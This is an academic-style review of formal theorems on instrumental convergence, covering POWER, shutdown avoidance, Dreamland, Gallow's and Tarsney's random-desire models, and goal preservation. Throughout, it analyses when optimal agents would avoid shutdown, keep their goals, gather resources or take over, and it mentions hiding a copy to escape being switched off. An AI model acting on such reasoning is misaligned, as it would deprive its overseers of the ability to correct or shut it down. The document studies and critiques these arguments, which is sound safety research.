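A reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its value when $\gamma = 0.5$ and 98 per cent when $\gamma = 0.99$. An optimal policy maximises the expected total discounted reward from every state.

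Turner and colleagues hold the states, actions and probabilities fixed and vary only the reward function, which represents the agent's final goal. They then look for actions that are optimal under many different reward functions. They use optimal policies to model highly intelligent agents, which leaves open whether agents produced by real training behave similarly.

### Power as an average

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The highest total reward an agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, measures how well it can achieve one goal. Averaging this value over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions gives a first measure of how well it can achieve goals in general.

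This average needs two corrections. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, over which it has no control, so they subtract $R(s)$. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent is adding up more and more rewards that count almost in full. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ turns the total into something like a reward per step. The definition is then

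$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.

The paper's own example is a tiny maze. From the start, the agent can shut down for good or enter a room on the left or the right, and it can't come back out of either room. Each room has an upper and a lower spot. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay at either spot indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay at the lower spot, but from the upper one it has to go straight back down.

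Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. After shutdown the agent gets the same reward forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. At the lower spot on the right its power is 2/3, because it can choose the better of two rewards, which averages 2/3. At the lower spot on the left its power is about 0.58 when it barely discounts the future, because it can collect the upper reward only on every other step.

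This definition assumes that the agent can find its best policy. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues point out that one possible policy is to buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They offer a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows about. Under that version, an agent gains power by learning how its world works, even if nothing else changes.

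### More options, and what "most" means

In the maze, the right-hand room seems to offer everything the left-hand room does and more. We can make this exact by representing each policy as a list of numbers, one for each state, that gives the total discounted time the agent would spend in that state. The agent's options at a given point are all the lists it could produce from there.

One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option in the second set into one in the first. If we swap each place in the left-hand room with the matching place on the right, everything the agent could do on the left becomes something it could do on the right. The left-hand options don't contain a copy of the right-hand ones, because staying forever at the upper right-hand spot has no counterpart on the left.

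The first main result has two parts:

1. If the options at one state contain a copy of the options at another, the first state has at least as much power for most distributions of reward functions.
2. If two actions lead to places that the agent can't reach any other way, and the options after the first action contain a copy of the options after the second, then the first is optimal at least as often as the second for most reward functions.

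Both parts hold for any discount factor. They depend on a precise definition of "most". Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states. One action is better than another for most reward functions if, whichever reward function we start from, at least as many reshufflings favour the first action as favour the second.

The proof pairs reshufflings of the rewards. Suppose a reward function makes left strictly better than right, perhaps by giving 1 to both spots on the left and 0 to everything else. Swapping the rewards between the rooms makes right strictly better. Every reshuffling that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many reshufflings favour right as favour left. When the larger set also contains an extra option that is worth using, strictly more reshufflings favour right for at least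 some starting reward functions. "Most" here means only at least half of the reshufflings that aren't ties, which can be far less than 90 per cent.

The matching condition is hard to meet. If one room had an extra corridor in front of it, the agent would spend a step there, and the lists would no longer match. The second main result gets round this by considering an agent that cares only about its average reward per step in the long run, which corresponds to $\gamma = 1$. Such an agent ignores what happens on the way and looks only at where it could end up, whether it stays in one state for ever or goes round a cycle of several. If one set of endings contains a copy of another, most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. (The theorem also requires that neither set has states in common with the endings outside both.)

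It follows that most reward functions don't favour ending up in any one permanent state when several others are available. Designers often represent shutdown as a single permanent state, so agents that maximise reward tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues apply this to Pac-Man, where running into a nearby ghost leads to one game-over screen and staying alive leaves thousands of endings within reach. Most ways of assigning rewards to the screens favour staying alive, although hardly any of them resemble the game's real scoring. The result doesn't rule out passing through a state that the agent has no reason to stay in for ever, as a robot might when it crosses the centre of a room.

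### An off switch and *n* rooms

A small example shows how large the effect can be. A cleaning robot can let its owner switch it off, which leads to one permanent state. If it stays on, it enters the hall and can then park permanently in any of $n$ rooms. The reward for each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the robot barely discounts the future.

Only the $n+1$ permanent states matter to this robot. Each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so "off" comes top with probability $1/(n+1)$. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore

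$$1 - \frac{1}{n+1} = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With one room this is 50 per cent, so there is no tendency. With three rooms it is 75 per cent, and with ten it is 91 per cent. Reaching Arbital's 90 per cent cut-off would take nine rooms. However, that cut-off was meant for goals that fit into a short computer program, and random numbers attached to rooms aren't much like those.

The 75 per cent result doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. Suppose the four permanent states in the three-room case have rewards of 5, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 assign the 5 to "off". In the other 18, or 75 per cent, the agent does better by staying on. Any four different numbers give the same answer.

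The discount factor does matter. On the way to a room the robot spends one step in the hall, which has a reward of its own. Averaged out per step, staying on is worth $(1-\gamma)$ times the hall's reward plus $\gamma$ times the best room's reward, and switching off is worth the reward for "off". Because that last reward is uniform between 0 and 1, its chance of falling below any number in that range is the number itself. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore the average value of staying on:

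$$\frac{1-\gamma}{2} + \gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

For three rooms, this is 75 per cent when the robot barely discounts the future, 62.5 per cent when $\gamma = 0.5$, and 50 per cent when it cares only about the next step. The percentage falls because a robot that discounts the future more gives less weight to rooms it would reach later.

The robot's power in the hall is also $n/(n+1)$, since that is the average of the highest of $n$ such random numbers, and its power after switching off is 1/2. In this example, the action that brings more power is also usually optimal. But Turner and colleagues describe a world in which the action that brings more power is usually not optimal. Going north leads to a state with power 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with power 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. So even in these models, it isn't true by definition that optimal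 agents tend to seek power.

### Where the proof stops

The results so far concern one agent and its own options. Designers might hope to switch off an agent that misbehaves. In their discussion, Turner and colleagues say their results suggest that an intelligent agent maximising its average reward in the real world would generally prevent this if it physically could. They also conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment".

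They present this as a conjecture. They say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why seeking power in their sense leads to disempowering others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The model doesn't measure how much power anyone else has. Any other agents enter the model only through the rule for what happens next, as the weather would. A robot that stays on without interfering with anyone has therefore avoided shutdown just as well as one that locks up its owner.

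The conjecture is still a reasonable guess. In a world where acting takes energy and space, an agent that wants more options will often want more of both, and other agents may already be using them. But this argument relies on facts about energy and space that the theorems don't include.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

One of Thorstad's objections to this step is what he calls premise-shifting. The case for catastrophe depends on the takeover claim, but the theorems are about avoiding shutdown. He thinks the theorems are most useful for answering a different objection to that case, that people could simply switch off an AI that was trying to take over. They help explain why a dangerous agent would be hard to stop, but not why it would be dangerous.

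Thorstad considers two ways of getting from one claim to the other. The first is that an agent might try to take everything, both to have more options and to stop people from closing any off. Thorstad answers that disempowering people could itself remove options, because there would be fewer agents left to deal with, a point he takes from Gallow. An agent that values its options also may not value them enough to cause a catastrophe for their sake. The second is that the theorems already show that agents seek power. But in this model power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales.

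Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer the best way to fill the gap. An agent that has avoided shutdown has time to gather resources. In their model, every optimal plan takes some resources from the region where people live if the agent is indifferent to that region, can gain more resources there than it uses to take them, and could do better with them elsewhere. This gives the conjecture a mechanism but doesn't prove it, because one model scores only the final state while the other counts rewards along the way, and nobody has formally connected the two.

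The repair also makes the argument depend on the assumption that the agent is indifferent to people, or cares about them less than it stands to gain. With that assumption, we no longer need to count reward functions. Thorstad readily accepts that such an agent would treat people badly, and says that he himself cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. He disputes the assumption that AI systems would care so little about people.

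Another difficulty is that the theorems guarantee only that a best plan includes at least one action that produces resources from the region, however few. A single solar panel in a desert would be enough. In the Bit Universe the agent uses up or rearranges nearly everything, but there every bit burns equally well and no one resists. To argue that an agent would take all resources rather than some, a defender has to show that the last ones are still worth taking. As with the informal arguments, that is most plausible for a very capable agent with an open-ended goal.

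Shutdown avoidance might also lead more directly towards takeover. Turner and colleagues' agent cares about the long run. People might switch it off one day if they still can, so it would be safer if they permanently lost that ability. Thorstad grants that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary for avoiding shutdown. Whether agents would see it that way depends on their alternatives, which might include hiding a copy of themselves or being so useful that nobody wants to switch them off.

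### Dreamland

Another of Thorstad's objections uses the theorem to reach an absurd result. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. Once inside, the agent can go from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave, and nothing it does there affects anyone. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room of the maze, so most reward functions favour going in.

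Suppose that, for the cleaning robot, "off" becomes a Dreamland with 30 states in which it can stay permanently, and there are still three rooms outside. The highest reward is then in Dreamland with probability 30/33, or 91 per cent. The same argument that implied the robot would resist its owner now implies that it would probably enter Dreamland without resisting.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between one sheep count and another and value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with the second answer, but it gives up the counting of states that made shutdown look unattractive. If 30 states of counting sheep are no more attractive than one, we can infer little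 from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

Turner's *MDPs are not subjective* replies to a similar objection, that the game-over screen in Pac-Man could be 5 googolplex different states, in which case optimal policies would tend to die at once. Turner answers that the modeller can't choose what the states are, because they depend on how the agent encodes its observations and actions. A claim about extra states is therefore a claim about the program, and in this case it is false. He grants that the conclusion would follow if the extra states were real and reward functions could assign them different values.

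The consistent reply to Dreamland is therefore to accept the first choice and deny that the fix is easy. In Thorstad's example, the only alternatives to Dreamland are two small rooms, whereas the alternatives to a real Dreamland would include everything else the agent could do in the world. An agent that stayed outside could presumably get a computer and count sheep on that, among many other things. Its options would then include a copy of Dreamland's options as well as others, so the theorem would favour staying out.

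This reply works for an agent that might assign any reward to any state, but it doesn't help with more ordinary goals. A machine built to make paperclips would give every sheep count the same low score, however many possible counts there were. It would avoid both Dreamland and being switched off because it would make no paperclips in either case. This weakens the case for Dreamland as a safety measure, but it also gives the theorem little support, because the number of states no longer explains the machine's choice. The explanation is the same as for Russell's coffee-fetching robot, which can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. If the robot's goal instead favoured being switched off, the number of states would make no difference to that either. Thorstad also objects that we learn little about the agent we actually have by reshuffling its goals.

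## Theorems about agents whose desires are unknown

Reshuffling an agent's goals makes more sense if nobody knows what those goals are. Gallow and Tarsney both assume this and put a probability distribution over everything an agent might want. They use decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty. Their agents maximise expected utility but, unlike those of Turner and colleagues, don't have to collect rewards step by step. Gallow concludes that the thesis of instrumental convergence is mostly false. Tarsney partly vindicates it but doubts that it predicts much.

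### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. He models her desires by assigning a number to each possible world, meaning a complete history of everything from the beginning of time to the end. The better a world satisfies her desires, the higher its number. A world can satisfy her desires even if she isn't alive to experience it, so she could want to die soon or never to have existed.

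Gallow isn't sure that a machine like Sia would have desires at all, and he suspects that training her for a task would make her more likely to want to do that task. He sets both doubts aside. For the sake of argument, he grants that if nobody designs her desires carefully, we should think of them as "sampled randomly" from all possible desires. By this he means three things:

- Our best estimate of how much Sia likes a world is the same for every world. Call this estimate $\mu$.
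- She is as likely to rate a world a given amount above $\mu$ as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

In Gallow's sense, an act is convergent if Sia has a better than $1/n$ chance of choosing it from $n$ acts. This is a low bar, since an 11 per cent chance is enough when there are ten acts.

From these conditions Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second. Let $D(W)$ be the number she gives to world $W$, and let $P_A(W)$ be the probability of that world if she does $A$. The expected utility of $A$ minus that of $B$ is

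$$Z = \sum_W \left[P_A(W) - P_B(W)\right]\left(D(W) - \mu\right)$$

Suppose Sia would rather rob a bank than take up gardening. If we reflect her desires for all worlds around $\mu$, a world she rated 5 points above $\mu$ is now 5 points below it. Every term in the sum changes sign, so $Z$ does too, and she would rather garden. Gallow's conditions make the reflected desires exactly as likely as the original ones, so every set of desires that favours robbery is matched by an equally likely set that favours gardening.

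For choices among three or more acts, Gallow also assumes that Sia faces what he calls a grand-world decision. The worlds she cares about include a record of what she did, so two different acts can't lead to the same world. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she might get more of them by stopping to turn people into computers, but she might also hate to stop, and Gallow thinks we shouldn't rule that out in advance. In a grand-world decision, every available act is the single best one for infinitely many possible desires.

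### A slight preference for sure things

Sia is still more likely to choose some acts than others. To show this, Gallow assumes that the number for each world comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. He then measures how little an act leaves to chance by its magnitude:

$$\lVert P_A\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

An act certain to bring about one world has magnitude 1. An act that could lead to any of three worlds with equal probability has magnitude $\sqrt{3\times(1/3)^2}$, or about 0.58.

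Averaging over an act's possible outcomes cancels out extremes. When an act could lead to three different worlds, Sia will often like one and dislike another, so the act's expected utility tends to be close to $\mu$. A sure thing leads to only one world, so she is more likely to find it either very good or very bad. It is therefore more likely to be her favourite act, and also more likely to be her least favourite. If she can choose between one sure thing and two acts that could each lead to three equally likely worlds, the sure thing is her favourite about 38.5 per cent of the time and each of the others just under 31 per cent. Choosing at random would give each act 33.3 per cent, so the bias is fairly small.

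Gallow sees no reason to think that this bias favours resources or technology. If Sia improves her own mind, she may well leave more to chance, since she can't predict what a cleverer version of herself will choose. If she is very disruptive, her death may even make history more predictable. A world without people might be more predictable too, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they fought back, which is hard to foresee. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

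He also proves a minimum. In a grand-world decision with $n$ acts, the chance that Sia chooses any given act is at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}$$

The probability that Sia prefers a given act to any one rival is a half. If Sia prefers it to one rival, that is evidence that Sia likes the act, so the probability that Sia also prefers it to the next is at least a half. With $n-1$ rivals, the probability that Sia prefers the act to all of them is therefore at least $1/2^{n-1}$, which is 25 per cent with three acts, 12.5 per cent with four and about 0.2 per cent with ten.

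This result isn't very comforting, because if wiping out humanity is one of three things Sia could do, she does it with a probability of at least 25 per cent. The same minimum applies to a harmless option such as gardening, so the figure depends on how finely one divides her options. Still, Gallow is arguing against the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome, which could be false even if catastrophe were fairly likely. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power "would be more than enough to worry about".

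### Choices that lead to more choices

Many decisions have several stages, as in a game Gallow describes. Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are five prizes and she has to take the last one when she reaches it, she has five plans, one for each prize. Each plan is equally likely to be her favourite, and four of them begin with waiting, so she waits on the first day with a probability of 80 per cent. For the same reason, the cleaning robot usually did best by staying on.

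Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should handle decisions like this. A resolute agent picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if the plan later stops being best. A sophisticated agent predicts what its future self will do and chooses with that taken as given. Suppose Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens and then sail on. If he is resolute, he listens and sails on as planned. If he is sophisticated, he foresees that he will steer for the rocks, so he blocks his ears or has himself tied to the mast. Gallow finds that both kinds of agent are biased towards choices that allow more choices later, though the size of the effect may differ.

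Gallow denies that this amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. With a maximum of ten rounds, she has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If each plan were equally likely to be her favourite, she would play with a probability of 91 per cent. The riskier plans leave more to chance, which would lower that figure, but Gallow still expects a resolute Sia to play. The example works because her death is another feature of a world, and she is as likely to rate it above average as below.

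### Two plans and many plans

In comments on a 2023 draft of Gallow's paper, one reader complained that none of its models contained anything like getting resources or improving technology. The reader accepted the proof that any two plans are equally likely to be preferred, but argued that the right question is how many of the best plans start with gaining resources.

Suppose a traveller whose desires we don't know can walk to either of two villages, or buy a bus pass and then go to any of six towns. That gives her eight plans, each certain to succeed:

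| First move | Plans | Chance that each plan is best | Chance that the best plan starts this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set off on foot | 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| Buy the bus pass | 6 | 12.5% | 75% |

She is as likely to prefer any given walk to any given bus journey as the reverse, but she is three times as likely to start by buying the pass. The worlds she is comparing already include the price of the pass and the length of the queue, and we assume she is as likely to enjoy queuing as to mind it.

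Gallow replied that such cases involve two biases in opposite directions. More plans involve acquiring resources than don't, but those plans are usually less predictable, and he had no idea which effect was larger. In the traveller's case, if each bus journey could end in any of three ways with equal probability, while the walks remained certain, she would buy the pass about 58 per cent of the time. The unpredictability therefore removes most, but not all, of the bias towards buying it.

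The reader then proposed a case in which neither bias should apply. An agent has a million steps to change a world described by a thousand numbers. It can change a number by 0.01 at each step, or spend the first step on better technology and then change numbers by 0.1. Every result is certain, and the technology doesn't change how many actions the agent can choose from. The reader expected the vast majority of random desires to favour getting the technology first.

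That expectation depends on dropping Gallow's assumption that Sia's liking for each result is independent of the rest. If she has four plans that make small changes and four that make large ones, this assumption makes her favourite equally likely to be in either group. But the four small changes lead to nearly identical worlds, and an agent that likes one of them will probably like the others about as much. They are then more like one option than four, so the best option is a large change about four times out of five. Another reader made this objection to Gallow directly, arguing that we should expect agents to value similar worlds similarly.

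Gallow asked critics of his distribution to suggest a better one, and there is no agreed answer. The critics are right about the first move, though, and his own result about waiting for prizes supports them. Whether that makes real agents likely to gather resources depends on whether doing so is more like buying a bus pass, which opens up new destinations, or taking a prize that ends the game.

### Whether rational agents keep their goals

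Goal preservation is the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow largely confirms. Suppose Sia can either keep her present desires and later choose between $a$ and $b$, or change her desires so that she will definitely choose $a$. Changing them leads to one world, in which she has new desires and gets $a$, while keeping them lets her choose between two other worlds. If how much she likes each of the three worlds is drawn independently from the same distribution, there is a two-thirds chance that the one she likes best is one of the two she can reach by keeping her desires.

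The result doesn't hold in every decision. Gallow describes a Sia who only wants to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand button, and pressing that restores her original desire, so the best way to achieve her goals is to change them. He also notes in the comments on his draft that a bias against changing her desires isn't a bias towards staying alive to keep them, because an agent that dies hasn't changed what it wants.

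The usual argument for goal preservation is stronger. As *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* presents it, an agent whose only goal is to maximise a utility function will never choose an action if it can foresee that the action would alter that function.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to keep their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Someone who thinks a superintelligence could have almost any goal can't rely on ends-rationality to stop it from changing that goal. So if abandoning a goal is irrational, it must be because the agent fails to take the means to something it wants.

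Southan and colleagues argue that failing to preserve a goal never means neglecting something the agent wants at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the first day she doesn't press it, but she has the goal and spends the day painting. On the second day she leaves the wall half-finished, but she no longer wants it to be blue.

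Southan and colleagues consider what they call the delay objection, which is that Marian's mistake comes earlier, when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows she won't get one if she loses the goal. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, but make an exception when the means is the goal itself. Their reason is that abandoning the goal can't make Marian fail to achieve it while she still has it, and afterwards it is no longer her goal.

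A critic quoted in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replies that this misidentifies what makes someone irrational. Marian can fail to get a blue wall without being irrational, for example if it rains. She would be irrational if she failed to take a step she knows is necessary for something she wants. Pressing the button is such a step, and she wants the blue wall when she decides not to press it.

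There is support for both sides in the philosophy of practical reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes a view on which someone who has an end, but doesn't intend the means she believes necessary for it, can become consistent by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief. On this view, dropping a goal is a perfectly good way to stop being inconsistent. Opponents object that giving up the belief seems less rational than either of the other options.

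Another participant in the LessWrong discussion suggested that the two sides have different agents in mind. Let $V_0$ be what the agent values now, $V_t$ what it will value at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world then. It could try to maximise either of these:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\right] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

An agent that judges the whole future by its present values has a reason to protect them. An agent that maximises the satisfaction of whatever goals it has at the time would want to switch to goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan said that the paper didn't assume the second kind of agent, because it claims only that abandoning a goal leaves none of the agent's goals unsatisfied, not that abandoning it satisfies anything.

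The critic seems right about the agents in these theorems. Gallow's Sia judges every option by the desires she has when she chooses, so if Marian reasoned like Sia and cared only about the wall, she would press the button. The timing argument does show that goal preservation follows only if "rational" includes this way of judging the future. Southan accepts that there may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals, such as that it cares about them as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. But that assumes something about what the agent is like, and the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to apply to almost any agent.

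### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney asks whether agents with unknown desires would choose more powerful positions. He assumes that these agents are certain their desires won't change, so he doesn't address goal preservation.

Tarsney's agents face a decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events that lead to one of a finite number of outcomes, of which there are at least three. A plan for getting through the tree gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this list of probabilities a lottery. Each point in the tree therefore offers the agent a set of lotteries. The agent can also choose between plans at random, so the set includes every mixture of those lotteries.

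Tarsney assumes less about desires than Gallow does. He assumes that a random agent's utilities are as likely to be assigned to the outcomes in one order as in any other, so no outcome is favored. He also assumes that every range of utilities is possible, and that there is no chance the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. He doesn't assume that liking one outcome is independent of liking another, or that utilities are spread symmetrically around an average.

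A ranking of positions can then be convergent in three senses, each of which requires a condition to hold for every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions. The ranking is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher one with probability 1.

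Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging over reward functions. Tarsney instead compares sets of lotteries, in four ways:

| Type of power | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | All the lotteries the other position offers, and some others | Strict |
| Interiority | All those lotteries, and small changes to each of them in every direction | Absolute |
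| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after swapping the names of some outcomes | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after swapping the names of some outcomes | Strict |

Suppose two otherwise identical cafés both serve tea and coffee, but the second also serves cocoa. The second offers more power in the sense of inclusion. A customer who likes cocoa best will go there, and anyone else tosses a coin. If nobody is indifferent between drinks and each drink is equally likely to be the favourite, two-thirds of customers choose the second café. The convergence is strict because this is more than half, but it is not absolute because some customers still choose the first.

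Interiority helps the agent whatever it wants. Suppose a machine serves each of the three drinks with a probability of one in three. A second machine lets the customer raise the probability of any one drink to 40 per cent, with 30 per cent for each of the others. Everyone who isn't indifferent between the drinks will use the second machine. Tarsney proves more generally that an agent that can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one can always improve on the best lottery in the weaker position.

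Permuted inclusion allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes. A café that serves only tea offers less in this sense than one that serves coffee and cocoa, because swapping tea and coffee turns its menu into part of the longer one. But an extra option may be useful only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down. The second lottery makes going down better for agents that prefer outcome 2, but it doesn't change which way any agent goes.

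### How the usual list fits

These results cover several of Bostrom's convergent means, if we idealise a little. A dead agent has only one lottery, whatever happens without it. If the agent could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power in the sense of inclusion, and usually more.

Similarly, an agent that gets free information can ignore it and act as it would have before, so it loses none of its lotteries and may gain some. I. J. Good proved a closely related theorem, that free information never makes an agent that maximises expected utility worse off by its own estimate.

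Money, energy and computing power come closest to interiority, if they help an agent with whatever it wants. Tarsney calls the link between these resources and interiority "a bit more tenuous", because few real resources help with every end. This link matters most to the escape claim. Where interiority holds, an agent will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position, if the risk is small enough. The theorem doesn't specify how small, since that depends on the agent's utilities.

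Gallow's complaint that power can be useful by definition might seem to apply to Tarsney's results too. Tarsney replies that they are elementary but still informative. He is more worried that they rarely apply, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening up others. For example, a student who trains as a surgeon gains many options but can no longer spend those years at sea.

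### Positions that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent, even weakly, if its strict comparisons must also be strictly convergent. This includes rankings by an overall measure of power, such as how likely the agent can make each possible event, averaged over all events.

The proof uses two positions. With three outcomes, one position lets the agent rule out any outcome and get a 50 per cent chance of each of the others. The other lets it raise any outcome to 60 per cent, with 20 per cent for each of the rest. Suppose the agent gives its best outcome a utility of 1, its worst 0 and the middle one $m$. It prefers ruling out the worst outcome if

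$$\frac{1+m}{2} > \frac{3+m}{5}$$

which is true when $m$ is greater than 1/3. An agent that is easy to please, and thinks most outcomes are nearly as good as the best, mainly wants protection from the worst. One that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one outcome it really likes. Both positions give the agent some control over what happens, but which of them more agents would choose depends on how many are easy to please.

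More information about the distribution of utilities would settle the question. If the three utilities were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the middle one would be equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, and two-thirds of agents would choose to rule out the worst outcome. But not knowing an agent's desires doesn't by itself justify assuming a uniform distribution.

This problem becomes less serious as an agent gets closer to absolute power. An agent with absolute power has every possible lottery available, so no other position can offer it a new one. An agent slightly short of absolute power loses little, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. If the agent can bring about its favourite outcome with 99 per cent probability, its expected utility is at least 0.99, however strange that outcome is.

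The risk an agent would take to gain power depends on how good its present prospects are. Suppose failure would leave it with its worst outcome, worth 0. If its present prospects are worth 0.4, it will try for power even with a 59 per cent chance of failure. If they are worth 0.95, it won't accept a chance of failure much above 4 per cent.

An agent can have even absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that they would go along with any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney leaves open exactly when disempowering others would be a convergent goal.

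### The assumptions that divide them

Gallow's and Tarsney's theorems are consistent. They differ mainly in what their agents can care about. Tarsney's agents care about outcomes, and can reach the same outcome in different ways. Gallow's Sia can also care about how she got there. Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off or stay on and do nothing. Tarsney assumes that the agent could get the same lottery either way, so staying on can't be worse. In a grand-world decision, the two choices lead to different worlds even if everything else is the same, and Sia might prefer to be off.

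This change removes most of Tarsney's results. If no world can come about through two different acts, the lotteries available after one act can't include any available after another, so neither inclusion nor interiority ever applies. Permuted interiority fails too, because each act rules out every world in which the agent did something else, so the lotteries available after it can't vary in those directions. Only permuted inclusion remains, which guarantees that the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position. In the game with five prizes, this means that Sia has at least a 50 per cent chance of waiting, whereas Gallow's stronger assumptions give 80 per cent.

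Gallow and Tarsney also differ over what to assume about an agent whose desires are unknown. Gallow assumes that the agent's desires are independent across worlds and symmetrical around an average, which rules out a population in which most agents are hard to please. Suppose every agent likes exactly one of three outcomes and doesn't care about the other two. Offered a choice between one outcome for certain and a coin toss between the other two, two-thirds of them would choose the coin toss. Gallow's theorem gives 50 per cent. Tarsney's conditions allow populations as close as we like to this one, so he makes no general prediction about such choices.

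Tarsney and Gallow also differ in what they assume about resources. Tarsney supposes, as an idealisation, that resources can improve an agent's prospects whatever it wants. If that is true and the agent cares only about outcomes, his theorem on interiority implies that it will almost certainly choose the position with more resources. Gallow does not assume that resources have this effect, and he lets the agent also care about how it gets them. He therefore thinks that predicting what such an agent would do requires evidence about the desires AI systems are likely to have.

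## Whether the theorems apply to trained AI systems

Developers choose how to score an AI system's behaviour and then train the system, usually by adjusting a neural network repeatedly until it scores well, so its desires aren't drawn at random. The trained system also isn't optimal, since it makes mistakes and overlooks good plans. Two follow-ups to the work of Turner and colleagues are meant to bring the mathematics closer to such systems. One drops the assumption that agents are optimal, and the other considers only goals that fit how the agent behaved in training.

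### Dropping optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that takes a setting, or parameter, and returns a choice. The parameter could be a utility function, the reward function for a training run or a number. In the paper's simplified Pac-Man, the player can run into a ghost and die, or turn the other way and end up with a cherry or an apple. Suppose the parameter assigns 10, 5 and 0 points to these three outcomes in some order. An agent that picks the outcome with the most points dies in two of the six possible orders and survives in the other four.

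The agent doesn't have to be optimal for this to happen. An agent that always picked the outcome with the fewest points would also die in two of the six orders. One that chose at random among outcomes worth at least 5 points would die a third of the time on average. A rule based only on points can't favour the ghost overall, because across the six orders the ghost gets each score as often as the cherry and the apple do.

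The general theorem compares a set of outcomes $A$, here the ghost, with another set $B$, here the fruit. A procedure is $n$-retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if every parameter that makes it favour $A$ has $n$ reshufflings that each make it favour $B$. The reshuffled parameters must also be possible ones, and no two reshufflings may produce the same parameter. It follows that

$$\text{number of parameters favouring } B \;\ge\; n \times \text{number favouring } A$$

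within any group of parameters that are reshufflings of each other. The proof extends the earlier pairing argument by giving each parameter that favours $A$ not one partner but $n$. In Pac-Man $n$ is 2.

Some procedures aren't retargetable, such as one that runs into the ghost whatever the parameter is. Turner and Tadepalli's main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. DQN, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward function of the kind they consider can train it to leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If the reward function gives more reward for the key in the first room than for the sword, this algorithm learns to stay. Swapping the two values makes it learn to leave and get the sword.

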